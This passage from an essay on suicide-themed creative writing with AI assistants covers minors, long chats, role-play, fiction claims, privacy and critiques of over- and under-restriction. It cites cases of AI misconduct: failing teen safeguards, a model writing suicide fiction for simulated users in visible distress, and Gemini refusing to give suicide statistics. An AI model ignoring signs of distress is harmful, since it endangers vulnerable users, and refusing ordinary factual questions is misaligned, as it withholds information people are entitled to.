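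Altman's rule for teenagers, which excludes suicide and self-harm even from creative writing, is simple, but a song may be the first way a teenager tells anyone about their distress. Kaveladze and colleagues worry that a stock helpline message at that moment could feel dismissive and discourage the teenager from telling anyone again. An assistant could decline to write about an injury and still ask the person how they are doing.

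With minors, the assistant should ask sooner and try harder to involve an adult, rather than assume that the company will. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that alerts to parents didn't work. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) describes testing by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which found that the teen product's guardrails weren't working as promised. The assistant also shouldn't promise to keep a secret, because a future alert might reach a parent.

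### Long conversations

Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move towards a crisis and back again within a single conversation, and that safeguards tend to weaken as the conversation goes on. An answer the widower gave at nine in the evening may no longer be true by two in the morning.

The assistant should therefore compare drafts as well as improve them. If the elegy was addressed to his wife in the first version and to his living daughter in the sixth, its purpose may have changed. That new information justifies a second question, even though he said no to the first. If the only change is that it has gotten late, the assistant could suggest that he leave the last stanza until morning.

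An earlier disclosure still matters after the user changes the subject. In Nepal and colleagues' tests, after the user turned to medieval history, chatbots brought up outside help again in 40% of conversations that began with a passive wish to be dead and in 68% of those that began with an intention to act. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which dropped the referral soonest, returned to it in 76% of conversations. Returning to it seems right after someone has stated an intention to die, but would be excessive after one melancholy line.

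### Role-play

Kaveladze and colleagues imagine a young person whose chatbot has spent months playing a zany alien friend. If the chatbot detects danger and suddenly talks like a counsellor, the change may be jarring, but conducting a suicide assessment in the alien's voice would be just as inappropriate. They leave the solution for developers to work out with users and clinicians.

A reasonable first attempt would be to step out of character briefly and openly. The assistant could say it is pausing the story, ask its question in its ordinary voice, and offer to resume if the answer is reassuring. It could also explain at the start that it will do this if it becomes concerned, so the user doesn't take the pause as a punishment.

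There are some roles an assistant shouldn't play at all. If a widower asks it to speak as his late wife, it might help him imagine what she would have said about the garden, but it should never have her ask him to join her in death. If he seems to be at risk, it should stop speaking as her, because he may take her words more seriously than a chatbot's.

### "It's only a story"

Some users will answer that the piece is only a story. This is usually true, and the assistant should count it as evidence, with a weight that depends on how often people in danger would say the same. If 90% of safe writers would say it and 45% of those at risk would, the answer halves the odds of danger. A 10% chance that the widower is at risk would fall to about 5%, and the assistant, having already asked, can return to the poem.

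In the fifth case, the same words would change little. If the chance of risk was 50%, they would lower it to 33%, still far above the table's 10% threshold for declining a goodbye poem. The user would need to explain the earlier remark as well as the poem.

The assistant can accept that the chapter is fiction and still leave out the suicide method, because that limit applies whether or not the user is telling the truth. If a character leaves a suicide note, the chapter can show his wife reading it and quote a phrase or two. A complete note that someone could use outside the book is rarely good fiction anyway.

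### Is this surveillance of art?

A poet could object that an assistant treats writers as patients when it looks for symptoms in every elegy. Poets have long written about wanting to die, and some would write worse, or less honestly, if they knew a machine was estimating how likely they were to mean it.

When a poem seems to be about its author, a good editor asks about it, and an assistant can do the same. Asking the writer, who can say that it's none of the assistant's business, is very different from reporting pupils' stories to their principals, as the school software did.

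But other people may read what a user tells an assistant, while an editor's question stays between editor and writer. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. A woman it calls Sarah used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. If someone like her could read the widower's honest answer, the question risks his privacy as well as briefly interrupting him, and he ought to know that before he answers. A company that wants its assistant to ask personal questions should explain plainly who might read the replies. It should also set a much higher threshold for human review than for asking a question.

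### Is it too lax?

Critics on the other side argue that an assistant shouldn't write about suicide for anybody. Magzter's *A BAD REASON FOR CHATGPT TO TALK ABOUT SUICIDE* attacks Altman's view that adults' freedom to write fiction justifies allowing it. The article is also sceptical about age restrictions, because similar efforts did a poor job of keeping young people off social media. That doubt is fair, since a 15-year-old on an adult account will get the adult answer. It is a good reason to keep methods and praise of death out of fiction written for any user, so that a minor who reads it comes to less harm.

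A complete ban would also stop a lot of harmless writing. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study in which Gemini wouldn't directly answer how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. Ateev Mehrotra, who co-wrote research on chatbots' answers to questions about suicide, told FOX 10 Phoenix in *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* that he could imagine cautious lawyers wanting chatbots to ignore anything containing the word "suicide", but said "that's not what we want".

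A harder objection is that a graded reply requires judgement that assistants may not have. Transluce found recent models writing suicide fiction for simulated users whose distress they should have noticed. A model that can't connect a remark in the fourth message with a poem in the fortieth can't match its response to the evidence, however good its instructions are. If a company's tests show this fault, it should have the model decline suicide-themed writing after any sign of current suicidal thoughts, but keep talking with the user, until a better model passes the same tests. This would be unfair to some writers who aren't at risk, and they could reasonably take their poems elsewhere.
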